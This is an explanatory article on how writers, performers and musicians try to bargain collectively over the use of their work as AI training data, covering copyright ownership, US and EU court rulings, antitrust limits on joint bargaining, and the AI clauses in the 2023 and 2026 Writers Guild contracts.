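# Collective bargaining over the use of creative work as AI training data

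## How creative work enters training data and who holds the rights

Collective bargaining over AI training data is the attempt by writers, performers, musicians, journalists and other creative workers to settle as a group whether, and on what terms, companies may use their work to build artificial intelligence (AI). Training data is the text, images, sound or video from which an AI model learns. Workers pursue this mainly through union contracts, licences that one organisation sells on behalf of many owners, and laws that would impose a licence on everybody. The subject became widely known in 2023, when the Writers Guild of America, the union of US film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days. The strike began five months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and Coyle (2023) wrote in *Hollywood screenwriters’ deal hints at future labor battles* that no issue in the strike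 resonated more than the use of AI in script writing.

The use of creative work as AI training data is harder to bargain over than pay because the person who wrote a script or played a part often does not own the rights in it. Most companies that train AI models also do not hire writers and actors, so a union negotiating with a film studio may not be dealing with anyone who wants the data.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval

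A large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, learns by adjusting its internal numbers to better predict the next word in a text. Developers do most of this training in pretraining, on a collection so large that any one work is a tiny part of it. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller set, chosen to improve particular tasks or change how the model answers. Developers can use a television script at either stage. In pretraining, it is mixed in with a mass of web pages, books and computer code. But a few thousand scripts might make up most of the fine-tuning set for a screenwriting tool, which would give their owners more bargaining power.

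In retrieval, a system fetches web pages when a user asks a question, such as one about the day's news, and the model writes an answer from those pages without being trained on them. A publisher that blocks the system keeps its future articles out of the answers. A developer has no comparably simple way to remove a work from a model that has already trained on it.

Copyright is relevant to training because training requires copies. The developer downloads a work, stores it, cleans it and feeds it to the model. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, an opinion for the European Union's highest court, Maciej Szpunar (2026) concluded that training a language model involves reproduction, which copyright owners ordinarily have the exclusive right to allow or forbid.

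### The route of one television script

Suppose a studio hires a writer for one episode of an American drama. Before signing, the writer can refuse the job or ask for a clause that keeps the script out of AI training, though few writers could win such a clause alone. Once the writer has signed and delivered the script, the studio ordinarily owns it, and the writer has no legal right to object to its use in AI training unless a contract grants one.

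The studio can now decide whether to train its own model on the script or license its archive to a developer. Coyle reported that the 2023 writers' deal did not prohibit studios from training AI on scripts they owned, but left the matter to the legal system and preserved the writers' right to assert that someone had exploited their work in training. A developer that wants an unpublished archive needs the studio's consent because it cannot get the files otherwise.

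Scripts also reach the open web when a studio posts one to promote a show for awards, a fan site hosts a transcript, or someone uploads a subtitle file with all the dialogue. A crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, then collects the page. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that about two-thirds of the data for Llama 1 and 2, early language models from the technology company Meta, came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives away copies of websites. The site's operator can try to block the crawler, and the studio, as owner, can demand that the site take the script down. The writer can't insist on either step, and nobody can recall the copies that developers have already downloaded.

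When developers train on pirated copies, rights holders have no chance to refuse. The evidence here concerns books, because authors' lawsuits brought developers' internal records into court. According to the *Kadrey* order, Meta first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Some publishers apparently ignored Meta, and only one named a price. One obstacle was that publishers generally did not hold the right to license books for AI training. Individual authors held it, and no organisation licensed it for them collectively, a finding the court took from an expert declaration that Meta itself had filed. In October 2022 Meta had downloaded Library Genesis, a "shadow library" of free copies, to find out whether such books were worth having, and planned to license them if they were. In spring 2023, after the question had reached chief executive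 Mark Zuckerberg, it decided to train on the pirated copies. It abandoned its licensing efforts after confirming that Library Genesis held most of the works on offer from certain publishers, which meant it could get them without a deal.

A developer can also buy the work. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, allegedly downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, but it also bought printed books in bulk, mostly second-hand, took them apart and scanned them. A developer could acquire a published volume of screenplays the same way. The seller of a used book has no say over whether it is scanned and no reason to ask what the buyer intends.

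The developer's staff make the final choice of what to train on, and can still leave the script out at that stage. Anthropic trained Claude on books and other texts that it had selected from a central library, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). The developer is also the only party in the process that knows what is in the collection.

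### Who owns the work

In the United States, most screenwriters' rights depend on the rules for "work made for hire". Under the Copyright Act, this category covers whatever employees create within the scope of their jobs, as well as certain commissioned works, including contributions to a film or television programme, if both sides agree to it in writing. The law treats the hiring company as the author of these works, so the writer never owns the copyright.

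Editors at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, recorded that the company owns the copyright in the headnotes, used them to train its own AI search product, and sued a start-up, ROSS Intelligence, for training on them too. Copyright law did not require the company to consult the editors before training on the headnotes or suing ROSS.

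Other creators own the rights at first and then sign them away. A songwriter may assign a song to a music publisher, and a freelance journalist may assign an article to a magazine. The buyer then gives or refuses permission to use the work. US law lets authors end most such assignments, but only after 35 years, and not for works made for hire. In much of continental Europe, copyright in principle belongs first to the human author, but screenwriters there still grant producers broad exclusive rights by contract, so permission often has to come from the producer.

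Novelists more commonly keep their copyright and license a publisher to issue the book. They are the clearest case of creators who can still refuse AI training, but Meta's experience shows the drawback for buyers, who have to ask thousands of people separately. Authors still have to read their contracts closely, because a broad grant of rights written before anyone thought of language models may leave it unclear who can license training.

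Performers are in a weaker position. US copyright law generally treats a film as one work and gives an actor no separate copyright in a role. In many states, actors have a right of publicity, which restricts commercial use of a person's name, voice or likeness. This right applies much more clearly to a synthetic copy of an actor's voice than to a model that learned from thousands of voices and imitates none of them. EU law gives performers exclusive rights over recordings of their performances, but performers usually transfer these rights to the producer. In music, a single track carries separate rights in the composition and the recording, so a developer may need agreement from both the songwriter's side and the record label's side.

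A union contract can restore some of the control that writers lose when a studio owns their scripts. For example, the studio may agree not to license scripts for training, even though copyright law would let it. But a contract binds only those who sign it, whereas copyright applies to everyone. A developer that copies a script from a fan site hasn't broken the union's contract, because it never signed it. It may have infringed copyright, but that claim belongs to the studio, which may prefer to do business with the developer. The union can reach an outside developer only indirectly, by getting the studio to promise to put certain terms in its licences or to enforce its rights.

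### Unions, guilds and collecting societies

A trade union bargains with the companies that hire its members, and its power comes from their ability to stop working if talks fail. The Writers Guild bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which negotiates for the studios. The guild's 2023 strike held up the supply of new scripts but not existing ones, which the studios already owned and AI developers could find online.

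The word "guild" is less precise. The Writers Guild is a union, while the Authors Guild is a professional association whose members are mostly self-employed book authors. It advises on contracts, lobbies and supports lawsuits, but its members have no common employer, and it cannot call a strike against a publisher as a union could. Its members negotiate with publishers and face AI developers in court. Each member can refuse permission to use their work, but they can refuse as a group only if they authorise somebody to act for all of them.

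Rightsholders authorise a collecting society to negotiate and enforce licences on their behalf, as Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* describes, and the society divides the fees among them. It deals with the companies that use the works, which can include AI developers that have never employed a musician. GEMA, the German society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued the AI music company Suno and largely won in July 2026, though CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) lists the judgment as not yet final. A society can withhold permission only for its repertoire, meaning the works that owners have authorised it to license, so a screenwriter whose studio holds all the rights has none to contribute.

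Union members can typically withhold their labour but own no copyright, whereas collecting societies cannot stop anyone's work and can only refuse to license the rights they hold. How much leverage that refusal gives them depends on whether the developer needs permission.

### The default in the United States

American copyright law has no rule specific to AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a defence that excuses some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. A "transformative" use, which serves a new purpose or adds something new, favours the defendant.

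Two judges of the same California court applied this test to language models in June 2025, within two days of each other, and disagreed about much of it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and fair. He also found it fair to scan books that Anthropic had bought, but not to keep pirated copies in a permanent library, according to a summary on Barry Sookman's blog (2025). Anthropic later settled over the pirated works for about $1.5 billion (Hogan Lovells, *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*).

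In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but wrote that unlicensed training would probably be illegal in most cases. He thought the thirteen authors who sued Meta had argued the wrong harm. He took market dilution seriously, meaning that a model trained on romance novels or biographies can produce endless competing ones, and people will buy fewer of the originals. The authors had offered no evidence of this. Chhabria also rejected Alsup's comparison of such competition to teaching schoolchildren to write well, because a schoolchild can't produce countless books with almost no effort.

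Another part of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Kadrey* ruling creates more difficulty for collective licensing. The plaintiff authors argued that Meta had cost them licence fees for AI training, but Judge Chhabria held that the law did not entitle them to that market. Every fair use deprives an owner of a fee the owner might have charged, so counting that fee as harm would decide every case against fair use in advance. On this view, a collecting society cannot prove harm merely by pointing to the training licences it failed to sell. Chhabria added that a developer who loses on fair use will often have to pay for a licence rather than stop, which is the outcome most collective bodies want. Neither ruling binds other courts.

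On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to decide a case about AI training, and it ruled for the copyright owner. It held that ROSS had not made fair use of 2,243 Westlaw headnotes. ROSS was building a direct competitor to Westlaw, and its contractors had used headnotes to frame legal questions for about 25,000 training memos. ROSS could have written its questions from some ten million judgments that were free to use, but it took the headnotes because they were quicker. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) highlights the court's response: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The Third Circuit's rulings bind federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not in California.

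The facts limit how much the case can help novelists or screenwriters. The ROSS system generated no text; Montgomery-Reeves noted that it only returned passages from existing judgments, and called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case". Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which speaks for rightsholders, Kevin Madigan nonetheless argued that the ruling should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). The Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), called the decision a disservice to fair use. The ruling helps copyright owners most where a developer builds a substitute for the work it copied. A general chatbot trained on a sitcom script is much less of a substitute for the script than ROSS was for Westlaw.

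### The default in the European Union

In the EU, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data "to generate information" such as patterns, trends and correlations. The permission covers commercial use and requires no payment. It does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right, a step usually called opting out.

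The Court of Justice of the European Union is now considering whether this rule, which predates ChatGPT, covers the training of generative models. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court's judges, gave his opinion in a case that Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, had brought against Google. He advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He still answered them for completeness, concluding that the exception generally permits training. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), states that the opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

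Szpunar was stricter about retrieval. He thought a chatbot that fetches a news article and answers from it may infringe the publisher's rights if it got past a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the bare facts. If the court follows him, news publishers will have a stronger claim over chatbots' retrieval and use of their articles than over the use of those articles to train models.

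The opt-out gives European owners something to bargain with that American owners lack, because a valid opt-out means developers need a licence for work they could otherwise use freely. But Wolters Kluwer describes the choice as one between exclusion and uncompensated use, with individual licences unworkable for single authors at the scale of AI training. It also reports that courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have reached different conclusions on what counts as a valid opt-out. In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution, which changes no law, urging the European Commission to clarify the rules and help sectors agree voluntary collective licences. The power to opt out belongs to whoever holds the rights, so the studio again decides for the television script.

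## When competition law lets creators bargain together

A novelist may refuse to license a book to an AI developer, or ask any price for it. But if a thousand novelists agree to withhold their books until the developer pays a price they have set, US competition (antitrust) law treats them as rival businesses conspiring against a customer. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws agreements "in restraint of trade", with no exception for small sellers. A single publisher that controls ten thousand titles can withhold them all, because it has made no agreement with a competitor.

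Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the damage to competition against the benefits. They treat price fixing, and boycotts meant to raise a price, as illegal "per se", without asking whether the group had the power to affect the market or a good reason for trying. In a strike, workers who would otherwise compete for jobs similarly agree to withhold their labour until its price rises, but this is legal because Congress exempted strikes.

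### The labour exemption and its limits

The Clayton Act of 1914 declared that human labour is not a commodity, and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 listed things people may do together in a labour dispute, including refusing to work. The Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, which covers Puerto Rico and part of New England, explained the resulting exemption from antitrust law in *Confederación Hípica de Puerto Rico, Inc. v. Confederación de Jinetes Puertorriqueños, Inc.* (2022). The exemption protects a genuine labour organisation that acts in a labour dispute, in its own interest and without combining with non-labour groups, even if it is not formally recognised as a union. Courts have added a second exemption for contracts that unions and employers negotiate. Without it, a wage scale that several studios signed could count as an agreement among competitors on what to pay.

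The exemption does not cover people who sell goods. In *Columbia River Packers Association, Inc. v. Hinton* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Pacific fishermen who owned or leased their boats and sold their catch through a union. The union wanted a canning company to agree to buy only from its members. When the company refused, the members stopped selling to it, and it could not get the fish it needed. The Court held that this was a dispute between sellers and buyers of fish. The fishermen had no employer and did not want one, so calling their organisation a union did not bring them within the exemption.

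Professionals who sell only their time can also break the law by jointly refusing work. In 1983 about a hundred private lawyers in Washington, D.C., earned almost all of their income defending poor clients at the city's expense, for at most $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. They agreed to take no new cases until the city paid more. Within ten days officials thought the criminal courts were close to collapse, and the city raised the rate to $35. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se. The lawyers argued that better pay would mean a better defence for the poor, and that they were exercising political rights. The Court rejected both arguments because the lawyers stood to gain financially from the boycott.

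However, they did not rely on the labour exemption. According to *Recent Case* (Samuel, 2023), the Supreme Court had left open whether the exemption covers people who sell only their labour but are not employees. The First Circuit decided that question in favour of Puerto Rico's jockeys. Horse owners hired the jockeys race by race, paying $20 a mount plus a share of the prize money for a top-five finish. The $20 fee had not changed since 1989 and was about a fifth of the mainland rate. In 2016, 37 jockeys refused to ride for three days. The racetrack and the owners' association sued, and a trial court held that independent contractors could not use the exemption. It tripled the losses, as antitrust law requires, and awarded nearly $1.2 million in damages.

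The First Circuit reversed the judgment in 2022. It held that the exemption depended on whether the dispute was about pay for labour or the price of goods, so it did not decide whether the jockeys were contractors. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, adopted a similar reading in a policy statement in January 2025. Neither the ruling nor the statement binds courts in California or New York, where many writers and AI developers work. The exemption also does not let contractors force a company to negotiate. As *Avenues for Gig Worker Collective Action After Jinetes* explains, contractors lack the right to strike and bargain collectively that employees have under federal labour law.

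### Why blanket licences survive

A collecting society that sells one licence for its whole repertoire sets a single price for the work of thousands of competitors. In the 1970s the broadcaster CBS argued that this made the blanket licences of ASCAP and BMI, the two largest US societies for songwriters and music publishers, illegal price fixing. In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that the societies fixed prices in the literal sense, but refused to treat the licence as illegal per se. Broadcasters needed immediate access to a huge stock of songs, which no songwriter could sell them alone. The societies also policed unlicensed use, which few songwriters could afford to do. The Court considered the blanket licence in some respects a new product, so it sent the case back for judgment under the rule of reason. CBS lost again in 1980 because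 it had not shown that buying licences directly from the owners was impractical.

CBS could buy directly because songwriters gave the societies non-exclusive mandates. A society with such a mandate can quote one price for everything, but cannot stop a member from selling separately for less. Consent decrees, which are court-enforced settlements with the Justice Department, have bound ASCAP and BMI since 1941. They require the societies to license any user who asks, and a federal judge in New York sets the fee if the society and the user cannot agree on one. Smaller societies, including SESAC and GMR, have no such decree. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, its May 2025 report on generative AI training, notes that SESAC and GMR have settled private antitrust claims. One of SESAC's settlements was modeled on the ASCAP and BMI decrees.

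These safeguards remove much of a society's bargaining power. Because its members must remain free to sell, it cannot organise a united refusal like the one that nearly stopped Washington's courts. It can still charge a developer for saving it thousands of separate negotiations.

### Screenwriters, novelists and songwriters

Screenwriters on a studio's staff are in the safest position. They can strike over pay, and they can probably also strike for a share of the fees when the studio licenses their scripts for AI training, or to stop the licensing altogether, since both demands concern their terms of work. Their protection from competition law weakens if their guild and the studios act together against an outsider. A pact between them to boycott one AI developer, or to fix what every studio charges for its archive, would involve non-labour groups and look like a cartel of studios.

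Freelance novelists are more like the fishermen. They own their copyrights, the books already exist, and a developer that trains on them is not hiring anyone. The jockeys' ruling is little help to these novelists, because a licence fee for a finished novel is hard to describe as wages. It might protect novelists whom a developer pays by the hour to write new training text. For existing books, each novelist can refuse to grant a licence, and novelists can lobby and sue together or authorise a society to sell non-exclusive licences, but they cannot safely agree on a minimum price.

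A society of songwriters can use the reasoning of the CBS case if its members stay free to make their own deals. The analogy is imperfect because a developer may have months to assemble a dataset, so it needs instant access less than a broadcaster does, though a collective licence saves it just as much negotiation. ASCAP would seem to need a change to its decree before it could sell training licences, because the decree, as amended in 2001, confines it to licensing public performances, and AI training involves making copies.

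### The European Union and Ireland

EU competition law also treats self-employed people as businesses, which generally may not fix prices together. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that this rule covered freelance musicians who stood in for members of Dutch orchestras, unless they were self-employed in name only. The European Commission relaxed its approach in September 2022, in guidelines on "solo self-employed" people, who have no employment contract and rely mainly on their own labour. They may bargain collectively over working conditions if their situation is comparable to an employee's, for example because they earn at least half of their work income from one client or work alongside its employees. The Commission also promised not to act against other solo self-employed people who bargain collectively with a client that has at least ten staff or a turnover above €2 million, which would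 include any major AI developer.

The guidelines less clearly cover licences for existing work. They exclude people whose business consists merely of exploiting assets, such as renting out a flat, and licensing an old novel for training might count as that. But the Commission separately promised not to challenge collective agreements that authors and performers make under the 2019 copyright directive, which entitles them to "appropriate and proportionate" pay when they license their rights. The guidelines state how the Commission will enforce the law, but they do not bind the courts.

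Ireland instead named specific occupations. Its Competition (Amendment) Act 2017 lets voice-over actors, session musicians and freelance journalists bargain collectively without having to prove that they resemble employees. Novelists and screenwriters are not listed, but unions can apply to add other groups whose self-employment is false or whose main income from such work comes from no more than two clients. If an AI developer hired Irish voice actors to record training speech, the actors could probably agree on a rate together. The act would help them much less against a developer that copied their old recordings, because that developer did not hire them.

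### Proposals for a safe harbour

Creators and the companies that publish their work gave the U.S. Copyright Office different answers on whether collective AI licences need an antitrust exemption. The Authors Guild, the National Writers Union and the Graphic Artists Guild wanted one, and the Authors Guild proposed the text of a bill. The Association of American Publishers called legislation premature, and the Motion Picture Association saw no need for it yet. The Copyright Alliance suggested asking the Justice Department for guidance first, and pointed out that many collecting societies already work without an exemption.

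In its own analysis, which appears in AGORA's *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025), the Office found nothing intrinsically anticompetitive about blanket licences as long as buyers can still go to the owners directly. The CBS case rests on the same safeguard. Because antitrust law is outside the Office's expertise, it encouraged the Justice Department to give guidance, including on the benefit of an exemption.

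In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) wanted regulators to go further. They proposed a "safe harbor", meaning guidance or rules from the FTC and the Justice Department declaring that producers of information may form joint ventures to negotiate with AI companies. They argued that such bargaining would keep AI from concentrating power in a few firms, but that fear of antitrust law may stop producers from organising. They also noted that US states may be able to help, because federal antitrust law generally does not reach conduct that a state directs and supervises. Guidance alone would not stop private lawsuits like the one a racetrack and an association of horse owners brought against the jockeys.

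The federal agencies have since withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, in December 2024, and asked for public comments on a replacement, on 23 February 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The FTC listed joint licensing and labour collaborations among the possible topics. In July the Justice Department restarted its business review letters, which give a group guidance on a plan before it acts, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026). A writers' society could use this process to ask about a licence for AI training.

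The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommended that Congress consider letting rightsholders negotiate jointly with AI companies without antitrust liability, but said such a law should not address when or whether a developer needs a licence. The administration believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful, and in September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defence against infringement claims (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*). An exemption on these terms would let creators negotiate together for payment without settling whether developers owe it.

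Representative Deborah Ross and three colleagues introduced a bill for musicians in June 2026. The U.S. Congress' *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026* (2026) would let musicians and songwriters who own their copyrights negotiate jointly with AI companies and large streaming platforms, or jointly refuse them a licence. To qualify, an owner must have earned less than $1 million in licensing revenue in the previous year or count as a small business. However, one condition allows only music owners and streaming platforms to take part in the negotiations. Read literally, it excludes AI developers that run no such platform, and perhaps also unions that negotiate on musicians' behalf, which may defeat part of the bill's purpose. WUNC (2026) reported Ross as saying that the bill would be difficult to pass in 2026 with a Republican majority in Congress.

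### The dispute over exemptions

The main argument against exemptions is that cartels raise prices, whoever the sellers are. In the Washington case, the FTC found that the old fees had attracted enough lawyers and that the boycott cost the city an extra $4 million to $5 million a year. Higher prices for training data could also reduce competition among AI developers. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, told the U.S. Copyright Office that licensing millions of works could exclude all but the largest developers and still pay creators very little. Music Reports, a music rights administrator, argued that existing societies had used their collective power against their own members as well as customers. An exemption without a size limit could also let major record labels join a boycott and dictate its terms. Even Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that collective action could produce "labor cartel"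 conditions that are unhealthy for markets.

Supporters reply that the buyers already have most of the power. Ross's bill includes a finding that streaming platforms can ignore a musician who rejects their terms, because losing one artist's work rarely makes a platform less attractive to listeners. An AI developer can ignore a single novelist for much the same reason. Higher pay can also improve what the buyer gets. The administrative judge who first heard the Washington case wanted to dismiss it, reasoning that better fees would attract more lawyers and reduce their caseloads.

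Large rightsholders need an exemption less because they can bargain alone. Universal Music Group told the Copyright Office that it preferred direct licensing to working through a society. A revenue limit like the one in Ross's bill would keep such companies out of a joint refusal, which addresses much of the concern that an exemption would entrench them. The limit would also weaken the refusal, since a developer that disliked the independent musicians' price could still license from the major labels.

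## What union contracts say about training on members' work

Screenwriters can lawfully strike over what a studio does with their scripts, which gives them more power over training than most creative workers have. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) has signed two contracts with the studios since ChatGPT appeared, one in 2023 and one in 2026. Neither stops a studio from training a model on a script it owns or from licensing that script to an AI developer. The 2026 contract requires a studio to tell the guild about certain licences and to discuss them if the guild asks.

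### The rights both sides reserved in 2023

The 2023 Hollywood writers' contract dealt with AI mostly as a replacement for writers. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the relevant part, Article 72, in full. Because AI does not count as a "writer", a studio cannot give a writer a machine-written screenplay and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. The studio also cannot require a writer to use ChatGPT, and it must disclose when material it supplies came from generative AI.

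Paragraph F acknowledges that the law on training is unsettled and that "each party is reserving all rights" the article does not address. A writer could therefore still argue that training on a script violated rights the writer had kept, and a studio could still argue that it owned the script and could train on it freely. The paragraph gives one narrow example of a claim the guild may still bring. It concerns writers with "reserved rights" under Article 16.B, which lets some writers of original television material keep certain rights when the studio takes the copyright. A staff writer who joins a drama in its fifth season would usually have few such rights or none.

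Summaries of the deal made the reservation of rights in Article 72 sound stronger than it is. WGA (2023) told members that it had reserved the right to assert that training on their material was "prohibited by MBA or other law" (the MBA, or Minimum Basic Agreement, is the guild's main contract). The Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* described a right to make this argument for "any writer", leaving out the reference to Article 16.B. Susan Abramovitch, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, wrote that the WGA had prevented studios from training on its materials without its permission. Article 72 contains no such ban. A reservation of rights only stops the other side from claiming later that the union gave up the point by signing.

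The guild also gained the right to meet with each studio at least twice a year, under confidentiality agreements, to review how the studio used generative AI to develop and produce films and shows. Paragraph G, which created these meetings, did not mention selling scripts to AI companies.

In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the chief executives of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Amazon MGM Studios, asking them to stop what its guidance page for members, *Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI theft of writers' work. The studios could sue because they own the copyrights, and Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney six months later.

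### The six conditions of the 2026 clause

The 2026 contract adds a second part to paragraph G, Article 72.G.2, which requires a studio to notify the guild in writing when it grants a "GAI License" (GAI stands for generative AI). The text that the guild and the studios agreed on 4 April (WGA, 2026) defines this license by six conditions, and a studio doesn't have to notify the guild of a deal that doesn't meet all six.

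The studio must grant a licence. A studio that trains a model on its own scripts does not grant one, since there is nobody to license them to, and neither does a studio that ignores a developer's scraping. Settlements are harder to classify, because a studio that accepts money to drop a claim over past copying has not necessarily licensed future training.

The licence must go to a "non-affiliated third party". Paragraph G does not define "affiliated", which lawyers ordinarily use for companies under common control. The gap is large because some studios belong to technology companies. Amazon Studios and Apple Development are both on the list of companies the contract covers, and their parent companies build AI models.

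The reporting requirement applies only if the developer compensates the studio. The clause does not define compensation, but cash plainly counts, and shares in the developer or free use of its software probably would too. A studio that contributed scripts to a joint research project without compensation would not have to report it.

The licence must cover "literary material covered by this Agreement", and the parties could dispute whether that includes finished episodes. Literary material is the contract's term for what writers deliver, such as stories and screenplays. A company building a video generator wants the finished episodes, with their pictures and sound. The WGA told members in a summary that the new duty extends to "the produced projects based on those scripts", but the clause itself mentions only literary material. The guild can argue that training on an episode uses the script,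 since the actors speak its lines. A studio can answer that the contract has a separate term, "motion picture", which the negotiators did not use here.

The other dispute concerns old scripts, which make up most of any archive. Article 2 of the contract restricts its terms on minimum pay and "rights in material" largely to work that writers were hired for on or after 2 May 2026. If the notice requirement is a term about rights in material, a studio could sell access to decades of earlier scripts without telling the guild. The guild can make a good case that the requirement still covers those scripts, because the studio owes the notice to the union, not the individual writer, and the new licence triggers it. The studio's reading would also mean that the clause applied to almost nothing on the day it took effect.

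The clause covers a licence only if the developer is training a "public-facing commercially available GAI system". That includes a chatbot sold by subscription, but not a model built for one studio's staff or a research model that is never released. A developer might also train a private model on the scripts, have it write new scenes, and train a public chatbot on those scenes. Read literally, the clause would not cover the licence for the private model, even though the scripts had shaped the chatbot.

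Finally, the training must be "for the purpose of creating new outputs". This condition probably excludes few deals, because Article 72 already defines generative AI as AI that produces content. It might exclude a licence that only let a developer train its chatbot to recognise copied scripts and refuse to reproduce them. A licence for retrieval involves no training, so the clause does not cover it.

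### Notice without consent or guaranteed pay

When a deal meets all six conditions, the studio must send written notice. The contract sets no deadline, and because the duty arises when the studio "grants" a licence, the guild may learn of a deal only after the studio has signed it. The notice need not state the price or list the scripts.

If the guild asks, the studio must then meet it to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The words "if any" allow for a payment of zero. The meeting is subject to confidentiality agreements, so the guild might know what a studio earned from a writer's scripts but be unable to tell the writer. On its guidance page, the guild loosely tells members that companies must give notice "including any remuneration for writers", which could suggest that a notice has to come with a payment.

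The same contract sets no rate for training and no formula for dividing what the developer pays, though it is precise about other ways of reusing writers' work. For example, a writer receives further payments, called residuals, when a streaming service keeps showing an episode. According to the guild's summary, residuals for an hour-long episode on Netflix come to $89,370 over three years at the contract's first-year rates.

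The guild kept its rights under the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law on bargaining between unions and private employers. The act requires employers to bargain in good faith over pay and working conditions, and to give unions the information they need to do so. The guild could therefore ask for a licence's terms and demand to bargain over a share of the fee. But the 2026 text also preserves the companies' rights under the act, so a studio can respond that licensing its archive is a business decision it doesn't have to bargain over. Even if the guild won that argument, the studio would have to negotiate but could still refuse to share the fee.

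### Four cases

The clause was written for paid licences to outside AI companies. Suppose a studio licenses the scripts of fifty new dramas to a developer for $20 million, and the developer uses them to improve its public chatbot. The studio must notify the guild and meet with it on request. The guild can ask for a share of the money at that meeting, but the studio doesn't have to give it any.

A deal that predates the clause shows how easily a large AI licence could fall outside it. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license hundreds of characters to OpenAI for three years, for its video generator Sora. According to Bleeding Cool, Disney said the agreement did not allow OpenAI to train on its properties and did not include performers' likenesses or voices. Without training, the deal would not have counted as a GAI License, even though its purpose was to let the public generate new videos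 of Disney's characters. Gizmodo's *Hollywood’s Labor Unions Respond to Disney’s Dystopian New AI Deal* printed statements from the writers' and actors' unions. SAG-AFTRA, which represents US actors and other performers, demanded transparency and performers' informed consent whenever companies use AI tools. The guild's clause would not have given writers transparency or a right to informed consent.

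A studio that trains a private model on its own scripts does not have to give notice either. The guild can raise the matter at its twice-yearly meetings, which cover the use of AI in development and production. Hiring an outside developer does not change this if the model remains private. In September 2024, the studio Lionsgate and the AI company Runway announced that Runway would train a model on Lionsgate's film and television library for the studio to use. A custom model for one studio, like this one, is not a public-facing product.

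Deals with an affiliate are the least satisfactory case for writers because studios don't have to report them. If Amazon Studios gave its scripts to Amazon's AI division, it would not have to report the deal, even though the model might be used in a product that competed with ChatGPT. An unaffiliated studio that sold the same scripts for the same purpose would have to report the sale. The exemption favours the studios whose owners have the most use for training data.

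The contract does not cover scraping by an outside developer, so the guild can only urge the studio to sue. If the studio instead settles and sells the developer a licence to continue training, that licence may well meet the definition, and the guild would then learn of it.

### What writers gained instead

The guild's public demands go much further than the clause. In April 2024 it endorsed a federal bill that would make developers disclose every copyrighted work in their training data, and it later supported a California bill that would make developers tell copyright owners how their works had been used. It describes training without consent as theft. In bargaining, however, the training clause came out of proposal 39 of at least 49 that the guild put to the studios. In its summary of the deal, the guild calls the health fund "a key focus" of the talks.

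The guild expects the contract to bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years. Of this, $280 million is new money from the companies, and the rest comes from a fund for parental leave. The companies' contribution rises from 13% of writers' covered earnings to 16.25% in the first year and 16.75% in the second. The guild's previous push for health money, in 2017, won a projected $66 million over three years.

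Writers needed the money because the number of jobs had fallen and the cost of the health plan's in-network care had risen by 13% a year since 2019. The guild estimated that a writer had to earn nearly $190,000 a year for the resulting contributions to cover the average cost of care. Members still had to accept cuts. From July 2027 a writer must earn $53,773 a year to qualify for cover, up from $46,759, and the most a member can pay out of pocket for in-network care rises from $1,000 to $2,500 a year.

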